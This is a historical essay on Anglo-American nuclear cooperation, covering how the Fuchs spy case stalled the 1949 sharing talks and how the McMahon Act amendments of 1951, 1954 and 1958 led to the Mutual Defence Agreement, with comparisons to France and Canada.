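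The British had suggested having nearly all the facilities needed to make weapons in small numbers, from the ore to the finished bomb. Wilson replied that the Americans had learned an enormous amount about weapons since the war and had built large, flexible factories. A British scientist who joined the American programme would add ideas to an organised body of knowledge, and the factories could quickly build a good idea into many existing bombs. If the same scientist stayed in Britain to set up a weapons plant, the work would occupy most of his attention for several years, and he would contribute little to better weapons even if he attended occasional meetings.

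He admitted that accepting this would "necessarily curtail" the British weapons effort for the next few years. Britain could still develop or make individual components at home where that helped the combined effort in America.

Wilson's plan is hard to fault as a way of getting the most bombs in the shortest time, but it rested on the assumption that Britain would be content to leave those bombs in American hands, which the British disputed. Attlee's ministers had decided on a British bomb in 1947 partly to avoid depending on an American monopoly. American bombers had been stationed in Britain since the Berlin airlift of 1948 without any explicit agreement about their use, and, as Brown points out, the British did not know what targets the Americans had planned for them. Under Wilson's scheme, Britain would have sent its best weapon scientists to America and relied on Congress, which had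 already ended one set of presidential promises, to keep the exchange going.

Even so, the British seem to have changed their position considerably. TIME's *Atomic Age Bombs for Britain* described a proposal in which the United States would make the bombs for all three countries for at least three years. Britain would suspend production but continue its research. In return, it wanted a full exchange of information among the three countries' scientists and some bombs stored on British soil. The time limit would have let Britain resume production later with several years of American knowledge.

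On 14 December, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* (1949) reported an agreement whose "keystone" was that Britain and Canada would give up making their own bombs. The report was premature, as a Foreign Office minister told the Commons the same day that the second round of talks was "not yet concluded" (Hansard).

The two sides still had to settle the hardest questions. The Defense Department doubted that bombs or atomic plants would be safe in Britain, and favoured having Britain ship its plutonium to America to be made into weapons there. Storing bombs in Britain also raised the question of who would decide whether to use them. The Americans had only recently ended the British veto in the Quebec Agreement, and the Joint Committee was unlikely to accept anything like it.

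### How MI5 caught Fuchs

During the talks, British and American investigators were closing in on Fuchs. American codebreakers, later joined by the British, had been working on Soviet intelligence telegrams since 1943 in a project later called Venona. The Soviet cipher would have been unbreakable if its users had never reused a page of the key, but they had reused some. By 1949 the codebreakers could read parts of reports from 1944 about a source, codenamed REST and later CHARLES, who had belonged to the British group in America.

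MI5 narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, according to *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023). Peierls had recruited Fuchs to the British bomb project, vouched for him and taken him in as a lodger. Officers tapped both men's telephones and opened their letters. They soon suspected Fuchs more than Peierls, who was innocent.

MI5 could not use the decrypted telegrams in court without revealing to the Soviet Union that someone was reading them. It had found nothing incriminating in Fuchs's letters and telephone calls, so it might have no case unless he confessed.

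Fuchs gave the investigators an opening when he discussed a security problem with officials at Harwell. His father had accepted a post at the University of Leipzig, in communist East Germany. According to MI5, William Skardon, a former police officer, used this as a pretext for a series of friendly conversations with him. In December Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew he had been a spy. Fuchs denied it, but a month later he confessed, saying that his conscience had made him speak.

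Skardon accused Fuchs in the same month that Wilson asked Britain to send its key scientists into the American weapons programme. Fuchs led theoretical physics at Harwell and had worked at Los Alamos, so he would have been an obvious person to send if nobody had suspected him.

Fuchs's trial at the Old Bailey on 1 March lasted an hour and a half. He pleaded guilty to four charges of communicating information to a potential enemy, and Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, sentenced him to fourteen years in prison. Goddard told him that he might have brought "the gravest suspicion" on the colleagues who had trusted him. MI5 had already acted on such suspicions on 3 February, the day the public learned of the arrest, when it applied for warrants to intercept the communications of several other atomic scientists to see how they would react to the news.

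### What officials said in the weeks after the arrest

The first American papers on the case are partly about American mistakes. On 3 February Acheson wrote to Arneson that he had just learned from Stephen Early, the Under Secretary of Defense, of Fuchs's return to the United States in 1947 for conferences at the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the note, which is at the Truman Library, Wilson had admitted Fuchs on the basis of letters Fuchs presented, without going through the usual security channels or informing the FBI.

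The FBI's file confirms that a British scientific official in Washington had asked Wilson to clear Fuchs, and that Wilson had done so by letter on 7 November 1947. The Bureau found no sign that the Commission had submitted his name for a check. According to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the conference advised on which atomic information the governments should declassify, so Fuchs, a Soviet spy, had helped to consider what was safe to publish.

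This was awkward for the Army and for Wilson, who had presented the case for fuller exchange only two months earlier. McMahon announced that his committee would discuss Fuchs with the Commission and question the officials who had been responsible for security when Fuchs joined the wartime project in 1943.

Senator John Bricker, a Republican, said he had always opposed using foreign scientists on atomic projects and that Fuchs's arrest made him "even more certain". Senator Joseph McCarthy made his first famous speech about Communists in the government on 9 February, and Kassimeris and Price quote the historian Richard Aldrich's view that the timing was no coincidence.

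The three governments suspended the talks when Fuchs was arrested. Acheson, who was Secretary of State until January 1953, wrote years later that the talks went back to the beginning and into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". This is the best statement from anyone in charge, but it comes from a memoir, and a memoirist may prefer to blame a spy for a failed negotiation when opposition from colleagues also contributed.

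The freeze may not have been complete at first. On 2 April the *New York Journal-American* claimed that Acheson, with Truman's approval, had chosen the diplomat Philip Jessup to revive the negotiations. The report, which also survives in Papers Past, said that the few senators who knew were amazed, and that others had warned Truman and Acheson that Congress would never consent to an atomic partnership with Britain. This one newspaper story is weak evidence of such a plan. The State Department's list of papers for 1950 does show that the American members of the Combined Policy Committee still met on 25 April, but no agreement followed.

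The British government was more concerned with repairing its reputation. Kassimeris and Price write that Attlee and his ministers realised they had to prove to the Americans that Britain was serious about security.

### Whether Fuchs wrecked an agreement

The timing and Acheson's recollection both support the claim, but the content of the American plan is a better argument for it. Wilson had proposed to bring British scientists into the American weapons programme "on a working basis", which meant accepting people whom British officials had cleared. The Americans had accepted Fuchs, a British scientist, at Los Alamos on exactly those terms, so his confession damaged the central feature of the plan. The arrest of a physicist would have mattered much less if the three governments had been arguing only about uranium.

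The opposition in Congress is the strongest evidence against blaming the Fuchs case for the end of the talks. Hickenlooper, Millikin, Knowland and Vandenberg were all hostile in July 1949, when Fuchs was still a respected physicist at Harwell. Exchanging weapon designs would have required a change in the McMahon Act or an agreement that Congress approved, so these senators could have seriously damaged any bargain. The Pentagon also had doubts about putting atomic plants and bombs in Britain. Britain's wish for its own weapons was another obstacle, though it had become a smaller one if TIME described the British offer correctly.

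Arneson does not mention Fuchs in his later briefing, but he was explaining why the Americans had been so restrictive under the modus vivendi, not why the later talks had collapsed.

Historians differ more in emphasis than in substance. Brown writes that the exposure of Fuchs "ended any small prospect of a joint program", which implies that such a program was already unlikely. He overstates the effect when he says that the confession terminated the modus vivendi, because Arneson's briefing, which he probably wrote in 1953, described that arrangement as still in force. The British government's historians, in *What's the Context?* (2020), judge that the case did not change "the fundamentals of atomic co-operation". They add that London and Washington were also quarrelling about China, because Britain had recognised the Communist government in January, and that the discovery of American spies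 tempered the accusations against the British. Kassimeris and Price see more damage. They call the effect on Anglo-American relations "hugely detrimental" and cite MI5's authorised history, which refers to a crisis, but their own research is mainly about what happened to scientists in Britain.

Hewlett and Duncan emphasize the quarrel over Cyril Smith's visit in 1948, when the partners fell out over plutonium for reasons unrelated to spying.

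The talks had made progress but had not produced an agreement when Fuchs was arrested. By the end of 1949 the British appear to have accepted most of Wilson's argument about where to make bombs, at least for a few years. Without the arrest, officials might well have produced a draft in the spring of 1950, but it would probably have failed in the Joint Committee or come out much reduced. The arrest ended the talks and gave their opponents a far stronger argument than they had had in July. The exchange of intelligence about the Soviet atomic programme seems to have continued largely as before, which suggests that American officials had not lost all confidence in their British colleagues.

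### Pontecorvo, Burgess and Maclean

In September 1950 Bruno Pontecorvo, who had worked with Nunn May in Canada and with Fuchs at Harwell, disappeared with his family during a holiday in Europe. Even without proof that he was a spy, the British government could not easily explain how a second Harwell physicist had gone to the Soviet Union so soon after Fuchs was imprisoned. Brown says that the British designed their inquiry specifically to avoid further damage to the nuclear negotiations, so officials in London evidently still thought the negotiations had some chance.

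On 25 May 1951 Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess, both diplomats and Soviet agents, vanished together. Burgess had recently served at the embassy in Washington but had no particular connection with atomic energy. Maclean had handled the subject there until 1948, and according to Brown he had informed the Combined Policy Committee that Britain was going to build atomic weapons. The Americans had to assume that Moscow had known a good deal about the partners' plans, their uranium and their disagreements.

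These disappearances made the talks harder to restart, but they did not end them, because the talks had already been frozen for months. British sentencing caused further irritation. American officials had thought Nunn May's ten-year sentence too mild, and he was released before serving all of it.

### Security standards and positive vetting

One remedy for American distrust of British security was to let the Americans examine it. American, British and Canadian officials met in 1950 and again in 1951 to compare how each country checked the people it trusted with atomic secrets. These talks were separate from the suspended negotiation on sharing, but that negotiation could resume only if they produced a satisfactory result.

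Until then Britain had relied mostly on what its critics called negative vetting. A department sent a name to MI5, which checked its files and cleared the person if it found nothing serious. In 1948 Attlee had announced that the government would remove Communists and fascists from secret work. Harwell dismissed three junior researchers that spring for their Communist connections, according to Kassimeris and Price, while Fuchs kept his post.

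Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, raised concerns about Fuchs in late 1946, and MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947. It found nothing because he happened to have temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers. MI5 already knew of the prewar allegations that he was a Communist when it first cleared him, but winning the war took priority and Peierls had vouched for him.

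Under positive vetting, candidates for sensitive posts had to fill in a questionnaire and name referees, and an investigator interviewed people who knew them before they could start work. Attlee's government moved to introduce it for atomic work after the Fuchs case, and Churchill's government announced it publicly in January 1952. Kassimeris and Price present it largely as an answer to American doubts. British officials had disliked the idea of prying into colleagues' private lives, and without American pressure they might have taken much longer to accept it.

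An investigation might not have caught Fuchs, because his friends did not know what he was doing and Peierls would presumably have praised him. But an investigator who asked about his politics in the 1930s would have had to record the answer. Somebody would then have had to decide whether a former German Communist should work on the bomb, a decision nobody had insisted on in wartime Britain.

The new caution also did harm. Kassimeris and Price show that MI5 watched Fuchs's closest colleagues for years after his arrest, and that tighter rules removed some scientists from work that gave them access to secrets. Genia Peierls had foreseen this in an angry letter to Fuchs in prison, asking whether he realised that people would now say of his friends, "if you could, why not they".

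### The amendment of October 1951

Five months after Maclean's flight, Congress slightly relaxed the McMahon Act through Public Law 235. The amendment allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to make specific arrangements to give another country Restricted Data on refining uranium, reactors, the production of fissionable material, and related research. The Commission still could not share information about the design and manufacture of weapons.

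The conditions were severe:

- All the commissioners had to agree that the arrangement would substantially promote American defence and security and would not endanger them.
- The Commission had to limit the data as far as it could, and to find that the other country's security standards were adequate.
- The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, had to recommend the arrangement in writing, and the president had to make his own written finding.
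- The Joint Committee had to have full information for thirty days while Congress was in session.

A single commissioner could stop an exchange, and hostile senators had a month to organise. Even an arrangement that survived these obstacles would have given Britain no information about bombs, the main subject of the talks in December 1949.

The condition on security standards was new. In 1946 Congress had forbidden the exchange of industrial information with every country, however well it kept secrets, until international safeguards existed. In 1951 it began to consider whether a particular ally could be trusted to protect particular data. Britain could improve its chances of meeting this condition by improving its vetting, whereas it could do nothing about the missing safeguards. The condition is the clearest effect that Fuchs and the other British cases had on the law governing sharing,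 although the clause that contained it made sharing slightly easier.

### Why the Rosenbergs faced the older law

Fuchs's confession also led to arrests in the United States. FBI officers interviewed him in London between 20 May and 2 June 1950, and he identified Harry Gold from photographs as the contact he had known as "Raymond". Gold led the FBI to David Greenglass, and Greenglass named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. The government charged Julius and Ethel Rosenberg with conspiracy to commit espionage under the Espionage Act of 1917.

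The main reason for the choice of statute was the constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws, since the atomic secrets in the case had changed hands in 1944 and 1945. The ban does not fully explain the choice, because the indictment described a conspiracy lasting from June 1944 until June 1950, and the McMahon Act had been law for nearly four of those years.

The older law was also more convenient for the prosecution. It let the judge alone choose between death and up to thirty years in prison for wartime espionage. Prosecutors had to prove only that the defendants intended the information to help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would, even if that nation was an American ally at the time. In April 1951, Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced both Rosenbergs to death without the jury recommendation or the proof of intent to injure the United States that the McMahon Act would have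 required.

On 17 June 1953 Justice William Douglas of the Supreme Court postponed the Rosenbergs' executions so that the courts could consider whether the McMahon Act's more lenient rule should have applied to a conspiracy that continued after 1946. The full court overruled him in a special session two days later, and the Rosenbergs died in the electric chair that evening. The majority held that the essential acts came before the McMahon Act, and that Congress had in any case left the Espionage Act's penalties in force alongside it.

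## The conditions on which sharing resumed, 1954 to 1958

When Congress replaced the McMahon Act in August 1954, it kept the ban on sharing atomic information with other countries but added exceptions. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954) repeats the old wording, forbidding any exchange of Restricted Data until there are "effective and enforceable international safeguards", "except as authorized by section 144". The sentence is now in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Policy of Commission*. Whenever American officials have shared Restricted Data with Britain under these laws, they have legally done so under an exception to a ban, and each exception has conditions.

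### What allies could learn after 1954

By the early 1950s American commanders were planning to use atomic weapons in Europe alongside allies who were allowed to know very little about them. A policy paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* lists the reasons for telling the allies more. They could plan their own defence more intelligently, and the United States wanted them to keep helping it obtain uranium. Officials also hoped that better-informed allies would support the United States in a crisis, which would give it "greater freedom of action to use atomic weapons".

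The Defense Department wanted to share much more than Congress did. On 4 June 1954, according to Papers Past's *Designs of A-Weapons*, Assistant Secretary Donald Quarles told the Joint Committee that the military chiefs could not do their part in arming NATO without authority to share information on how to design and make weapons. Under his proposal, the president would have decided how much to share. Congress refused and expressly prohibited sharing this information.

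For civil purposes, the 1954 Act let the Atomic Energy Commission share data on the subjects Congress had opened in October 1951, as well as on health and safety and the peaceful uses of atomic energy. For military purposes, the Defense Department could give an ally the information it needed to make defence plans, train its forces and judge what an enemy could do. Britain, for example, could learn the size and weight of an American bomb, how to deliver it and how much damage it would do, but only if the Commission and the Defense Department agreed that this would not reveal anything important about the bomb's nuclear components.

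Any exchange required a formal agreement, which had to go through three stages:

1. The responsible agency sent the president a draft in which the ally guaranteed to maintain agreed security standards, to pass nothing to unauthorised people or other countries, and to use no American material for military purposes.
2. The president found in writing that the agreement would promote American defence and security and would not create an "unreasonable risk".
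3. The draft lay before the Joint Committee for thirty days while Congress was in session.

These conditions were easier to meet than those of the 1951 amendment, under which a single commissioner could block an exchange.

Britain and the United States signed two agreements on 15 June 1955. The civil agreement allowed them to exchange secret data on reactors, and the military one gave British planners information about the use and effects of American weapons. By then Britain had tested an atomic bomb, supplied its first bombs to the Royal Air Force and announced that it would build a hydrogen bomb, but neither agreement gave its weapon designers any help with this work.

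Congress had allowed the two governments to exchange data on "reactor development" without saying whether this included reactors for submarines and other military uses. The Attorney General had advised that their agreements were lawful, but the Joint Committee disagreed about some of the reactor data. Its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson (1956), told Eisenhower on 27 July that the committee had no objection to sharing a small "package power" reactor that had immediate non-military uses. He blamed the dispute on "honest differences of opinion" about the Act. Congress resolved this two years later by inserting the word "civilian" before "reactor development" and dealing with military reactors separately.

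### What the 1958 amendment required

Eisenhower signed U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958) on 2 July 1958. It opened up much of what Congress had withheld four years earlier.

| What an ally might want | Under the 1954 Act | After July 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Data on civil reactors | Allowed | Allowed |
| Data for war plans and training | Allowed, but almost nothing on design | Allowed, including any design data needed |
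| Submarine reactors and their fuel | Data disputed; no transfers | Allowed |
| Data on designing and making weapons | Barred | Only for an ally that had made "substantial progress" |
| Non-nuclear parts of weapons, and nuclear material for them | Barred | Only for an ally that had made "substantial progress" |
| Complete weapons | Barred | Barred |

The president still had to find that the cooperation would promote American security without unreasonable risk. For military cooperation, the ally also had to be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence under an international arrangement, which in practice meant NATO. The Commission could share weapon designs only if the ally had also made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons and needed the information to improve its ability to design, develop or make them.

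Congress also gave itself a stronger power to object to military agreements. Each agreement had to wait sixty days while Congress was in session, and the two houses could stop it with a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. For the rest of that Congress, the wait was only thirty days, so an agreement with Britain could take effect the same summer. The 1946 Act had required both houses to vote before the ban could end, but from 1958 an agreement approved by the president went ahead unless both houses voted against it.

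In September 1959 Eisenhower delegated many decisions about particular items of information to the Commission and the Defense Department, acting jointly. Kennedy (1961), in *Executive Order 10956*, took back some control by requiring the agencies to refer certain decisions to him and wait fifteen days in case he disapproved.

Congress did not define "substantial progress" in the amendment, but the Joint Committee did in Senate Report 1654, its report on the bill. The ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, and it needed its own laboratories, factories, testing station and trained staff; theoretical knowledge and a few test explosions would not be enough.

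### Britain, France and Canada under the test

Britain met this definition in 1958. It made plutonium at Windscale in north-west England, designed weapons at Aldermaston, west of London, and had tested them in Australia and the Pacific. No other ally was close to meeting the definition, and the committee almost certainly wrote it with Britain in mind.

France wanted the same treatment. In March 1957 the American and British foreign ministers discussed a French request for technical help and whether to assist or hinder the French weapons programme, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between John Foster Dulles and Selwyn Lloyd* (1957). On 5 July 1958, three days after Eisenhower signed the amendment, Dulles met Charles de Gaulle, the new French leader, in Paris. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958) records that Dulles offered to train French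 forces to use American nuclear weapons, adapt French equipment to deliver them and help with submarine propulsion. France did not need to have made progress on a bomb to receive any of this help.

De Gaulle replied that France would explode an atomic device within months. He would accept American weapons on French soil if France controlled them, but said an arrangement in which an American gave the order to fire had "little interest". He also remarked that the Soviet government used the Communist Party as an excuse "much as you do the American Congress". This was a little unfair, since the Joint Committee had firm views of its own and in July 1959 restated its strict definition of progress and its worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. When the secretary general of NATO, Paul-Henri Spaak, suggested that France might get the same treatment as Britain, American diplomats called the idea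 "entirely incorrect" in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1959).

France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and a second on 1 April. Ten days later John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, met French atomic officials in Paris. They asked how the two tests had affected France's eligibility and whether the Americans would like to send a mission to inspect its progress. McCone answered that the law and the Joint Committee's report ruled out any finding that France had made enough progress. He saw no point in a mission, and said that helping France with underground tests would undermine the American position in the disarmament talks at Geneva.

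Bertrand Goldschmidt, one of the French officials, then asked whether enriched uranium for weapons might be easier to get than information on making them. The U.S. State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960) records that McCone saw "a possibility of distinguishing" between the two and thought the mood might change within a year. But Congress had applied the same test of substantial progress to nuclear material for weapons, so France would still have needed either a new finding or a change in the law.

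The United States was willing to offer less sensitive help. Two days before the meeting, the State Department had told its embassy to start negotiating an agreement on training, according to the department's *Editorial Note*. The two countries signed it on 27 July 1961. The agreement, printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961), covers war plans, training and parts of delivery systems, but excludes weapons, their parts and nuclear material. The committee's chairman compared it to agreements with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy. France had tested four bombs by then, but the agreement gave it much the same help as allies that had tested none.

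Two years later President Kennedy took a different view. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* reported that, at a press conference at the start of August 1963, he said he recognised France as a nuclear power under the Act. France had carried out more tests since 1960, but the finding depended partly on what Kennedy hoped to get in return, which was French cooperation with the new treaty banning most nuclear tests and with NATO's nuclear defence. De Gaulle did not take up the offer, and France stayed out of the treaty.

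Canada's position was odder, because it had been a partner since 1943 and had its own reactors, uranium and trained physicists. It could probably have built a bomb if its government had chosen to. Since it had not, it lacked the kind of progress Congress required, and its long record of cooperation did not count towards this part of the test. The United States signed a more limited agreement with Canada in 1959, which was useful for planning the joint defence of North America but did not cover weapon design.

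### Why Congress acted in 1958

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, off the north-west coast of Australia. It needed that test and later ones to meet the 1958 standard. But Congress still did not allow weapon designs to be shared when it rewrote the law in 1954, so something else must explain why it allowed this in 1958.

The wish to repair relations after the Suez crisis can explain only a small part of what Britain received. Britain and France invaded Egypt in the autumn of 1956 without telling Eisenhower, who used financial pressure to make the British withdraw. Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, who became prime minister in January 1957, both wanted to repair relations, and this probably made Eisenhower more willing to help. But Holmes adds that negotiations between the British and American armed forces continued throughout the crisis, so there was less to rebuild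 than the public quarrel suggested. France had also taken part in the invasion, yet it gained no access to weapon designs.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 25 October, Eisenhower and Macmillan issued a Declaration of Common Purpose in Washington. In it, Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act so that scientists from the United States, Britain and other friendly countries could work closely together.

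The short interval suggests that Sputnik hastened the promise, and Dulles's talk with de Gaulle shows why the allies had become more valuable. Dulles admitted that the United States had not fully caught up with Soviet missiles. American intermediate-range missiles could offset the new Soviet ones, but only if the United States could find suitable sites, which an ally in Europe could provide. In February 1958, Britain agreed to accept sixty American Thor missiles.

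Britain's first really successful hydrogen bomb exploded on 8 November 1957, two weeks after the declaration, so it could not have prompted Eisenhower's promise, although some accounts give it as the reason. British scientists had tested designs over the Pacific in May and June, but the explosions were smaller than they had hoped for. The November test was still very useful to Eisenhower's officials when they had to persuade Congress to keep the promise.

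Eisenhower had another reason to push the amendment through. While his government prepared for a summit with the Soviet Union, Dulles recommended offering to suspend nuclear tests under inspection. He warned that the British and French attitude would be "much influenced by the prospects of getting the Atomic Energy Act amended". If Britain gave up testing before it had perfected its designs, it would need American data to finish them.

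Better British security explains little about when sharing resumed. Britain had adopted positive vetting by 1952, but Congress still barred the sharing of weapon designs in 1954. Security also does not explain why Britain received more than other allies. Every partner had to guarantee agreed security standards, including Greece and Turkey, which received no weapon designs. When McCone turned down France's request in 1960, he did not mention any doubts about French security, though he may have been sparing his hosts' feelings.

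Reforms in British security were still necessary. Eisenhower could hardly have certified that sharing designs carried no unreasonable risk if Britain had still been clearing people as casually as it had cleared Fuchs, and a new spy case during the 1958 debate might well have defeated the amendment. The reforms removed an objection to sharing, but Congress wanted to share because of Sputnik, the missile sites and a British programme that had something to offer in return.

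### What the Mutual Defence Agreement covers

American and British representatives signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in Washington on 3 July 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the amendment. It came into force on 4 August and allowed the two governments to exchange information on military plans, training, delivery systems and military reactors, and on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. The United States also agreed to let Britain buy a complete submarine reactor and fuel for it. The reactor went into HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's first nuclear submarine.

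Weapon scientists from the two countries met before the end of August. In the U.S. State Department's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*, the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission reported that some of the British information "generally paralleled" what the Americans had told them. The British had then gone further and described the general state of their weapons development and what they needed. This is good evidence that Britain had made substantial progress, although the acting chairman had an interest in showing that the exchange was worthwhile. By the autumn of 1959 the two countries had set up fifteen joint working groups to continue the exchange.

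The original agreement covered weapon information but not the transfer of weapon parts or nuclear material for weapons. The governments added these in an amendment signed in May 1959. Under it, Britain sent plutonium to the United States and received highly enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in many nuclear weapons. Each country had more of one material than it needed, so the exchange let both build less new production capacity. The agreement never allowed the transfer of complete nuclear weapons.

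The provisions on transferring materials and equipment had an expiry date, which the two governments extended several times, usually for ten years. The last extension ran to the end of 2024. They removed the date in an amendment that year, so the arrangement now continues indefinitely unless they end it. It remains the legal basis for nuclear weapons cooperation between them.

Holmes argues, using British documents he obtained through a freedom of information request, that the agreement created a lopsided relationship and ended the British pursuit of an independent deterrent "completely". Britain did become dependent in important ways, because it soon based warheads on American designs and from 1963 bought American missiles for its submarines. But "completely" is too strong, because Britain still made its own warheads and kept the power to decide whether to use them. It had also depended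 on American goodwill before 1958, when it received much less in return.

### Having to build the bomb first

The United States had refused to help Britain build a bomb, and later made its help conditional on Britain having already built one. Britain therefore became eligible for American knowledge only after showing that it could manage without it. By then it had spent more than a decade working out things that American scientists already knew.

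The rule makes more sense if its main purpose was to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. If the United States gave designs to an ally without a bomb, it would create another nuclear power, but Britain already was one. An ally with a working programme could also contribute its own ideas, as the British did in August 1958.

The test did nothing to protect against spies, because learning to make bombs does not make a country better at keeping secrets. A Soviet agent at Aldermaston after 1958 would have had access to more American secrets than Fuchs had at Harwell. Congress relied on the security guarantees and the president's judgement of risk to deal with that danger.

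The new law offered weapon designs only to countries that had already built the bomb, which had the obvious drawback of giving others a reason to build one. Dulles himself told de Gaulle that it would be wasteful for one NATO country after another to start its own programme. French officials took the law literally when they asked McCone what two explosions had earned them. The law probably did not cause the French programme, though, because de Gaulle told Dulles just three days after the amendment became law that a French explosion was only months away. Canada's government was not tempted by the offer either, because it did not want a bomb of its own.

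When an ally was determined to have the bomb, the American refusal mainly made it more expensive. Goldschmidt had stressed to McCone that France's uranium enrichment plant would be very expensive. By April 1960 France had already spent "very sizeable" sums on it, but the heaviest commitments were due later that year, so American uranium might have saved much of the expense. France built the plant anyway, and by 1967 it was producing highly enriched uranium for French weapons.

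## Whether the secrecy and the cutoff protected anything

The American refusal to share cost Britain and France money and time, but a defender of the policy could reply that the country to worry about was the Soviet Union. To justify the secrecy law and the cutoff as protection against Soviet bombs, he would have to establish four things:

1. In 1946 the United States still had important secrets that Soviet agents had not stolen.
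2. Allies were one of the main channels through which secrets leaked.
3. Withholding information slowed the Soviet programme.
4. The gain was worth more than the cost.

These claims could hold for the secrecy law but not the cutoff. The law kept atomic information from everyone without clearance. The cutoff denied it to a friendly government, which hurt the Soviet Union only if that government would otherwise have leaked it.

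### What was left to protect in 1946

Soviet intelligence already had much more than Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb. The physicist Yakov Terletsky joined the Soviet secret police's atomic espionage department just after the war and found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American. His account appears in *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, and mentions reactors, gaseous diffusion plants and journal entries on the testing of the bomb.

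The American government had also disclosed a good deal. Days after Hiroshima it published a history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The book sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946 and soon appeared in Russian (Shapin, *Loose Talk*, 2021).

What remained secret was mostly practical knowledge. Churchill told the Commons in November 1945 that the Americans should guard their "practical production methods", which nobody could hand over as a set of formulas. Fuchs seems to have known little about producing plutonium. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's staff report *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) suggested that Pontecorvo might have filled this gap, but acknowledged that this was speculation. The engineering of the Hanford reactors may therefore have been fairly well protected in 1946, although the Soviet Union still produced enough plutonium for a bomb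 by 1949.

The most valuable secret of the next decade, a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, did not yet exist in 1946. Physicists at Los Alamos hoped then to use an atomic bomb to ignite a long tube of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but this would not have worked. In the spring of 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that works, in which radiation from an atomic bomb first compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel.

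American law could not take away what Fuchs had already learned about early work on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, where he stayed until June 1946. In 1948, when the McMahon Act had been in force for more than a year, he gave Soviet intelligence a description of a hydrogen bomb that included the idea of compression by radiation.

American physicists disagreed about how much this had helped. In May 1952, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Bethe wrote that every important point of the early American programme had turned out to be wrong, so a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's reports "must have led to the same failure". Teller replied that small changes to the early ideas could have led to the right design, and that Fuchs might have given away the crucial one. Teller was a quarrelsome witness on this subject, and the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the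 Super* (2026) reports that he refused even to co-sign the hydrogen bomb patent with Ulam.

Both men were partly right. German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist who later worked through the Russian presidential archive, confirmed that Fuchs had passed on the idea of compression by radiation. But Soviet scientists did not see its importance, and they kept working on the tube until early 1954, when they developed their own version of the Teller-Ulam design. The bomb they had tested in August 1953 was a different, Soviet invention with a yield of almost half a megaton (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*).

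Some writers think the 1951 design leaked. A book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman blames a spy at Los Alamos, but historians found its case sketchy, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggest that fallout from the first American test, in November 1952, showed Soviet scientists that the fuel had burned under strong compression. But Goncharov's evidence is that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from that test. If Hirsch and Mathews are right, the test itself gave the secret away, and no restriction on documents or allies would have protected it.

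The Americans could also be careless. Soon after the same test, on a train in the United States, the Princeton physicist John Wheeler lost a paper containing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, as *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* in Physics Today describes. Nobody has shown that the paper reached Moscow.

The first claim therefore holds, mainly because of what American scientists had yet to discover.

### The channels through which secrets leaked

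In 1951, allies looked like the main source of atomic leaks. The Joint Committee's staff counted four people who had betrayed atomic secrets, and only Greenglass was American. The staff also knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States since mid-1946, whereas Fuchs had continued spying in Britain.

In the summer of 1950, a secret summary by the Armed Forces Security Agency, the American military's codebreaking organisation, claimed that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the wartime atomic spy ring, although Theodore Hall was still free (AFSA, 1950).

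Historians have since added several Americans to the list of known atomic spies. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), the historian describes three of them. George Koval, an American-born Soviet agent, worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge because the US Army happened to send him there. Russell McNutt was an engineer at Kellex, the company that designed Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant, and Clarence Hiskey was a chemist in New York and Chicago. The fourth known spy at Los Alamos, the American Oscar Seborer, came to light only in 2019, according to Newser's *Newly Uncovered Atomic Spy May Have Been Key for Soviets* (2020).

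The list of British sources has grown too. John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister who oversaw the early British project, passed its reports to Moscow. *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009) identifies the Austrian chemist Engelbert Broda as another spy.

| Person | Nationality | Employer | Place of work | Could the cutoff have limited what he passed on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born, British | British project | New York, Los Alamos, Harwell | Yes, for American work after 1946 |
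| Bruno Pontecorvo (unproven) | Italian-born, British from 1948 | British and Canadian projects | Montreal, Chalk River, Harwell | Possibly |
| Donald Maclean | British | Foreign Office | Washington, London | Very little; he dealt with policy, which the allies still discussed |
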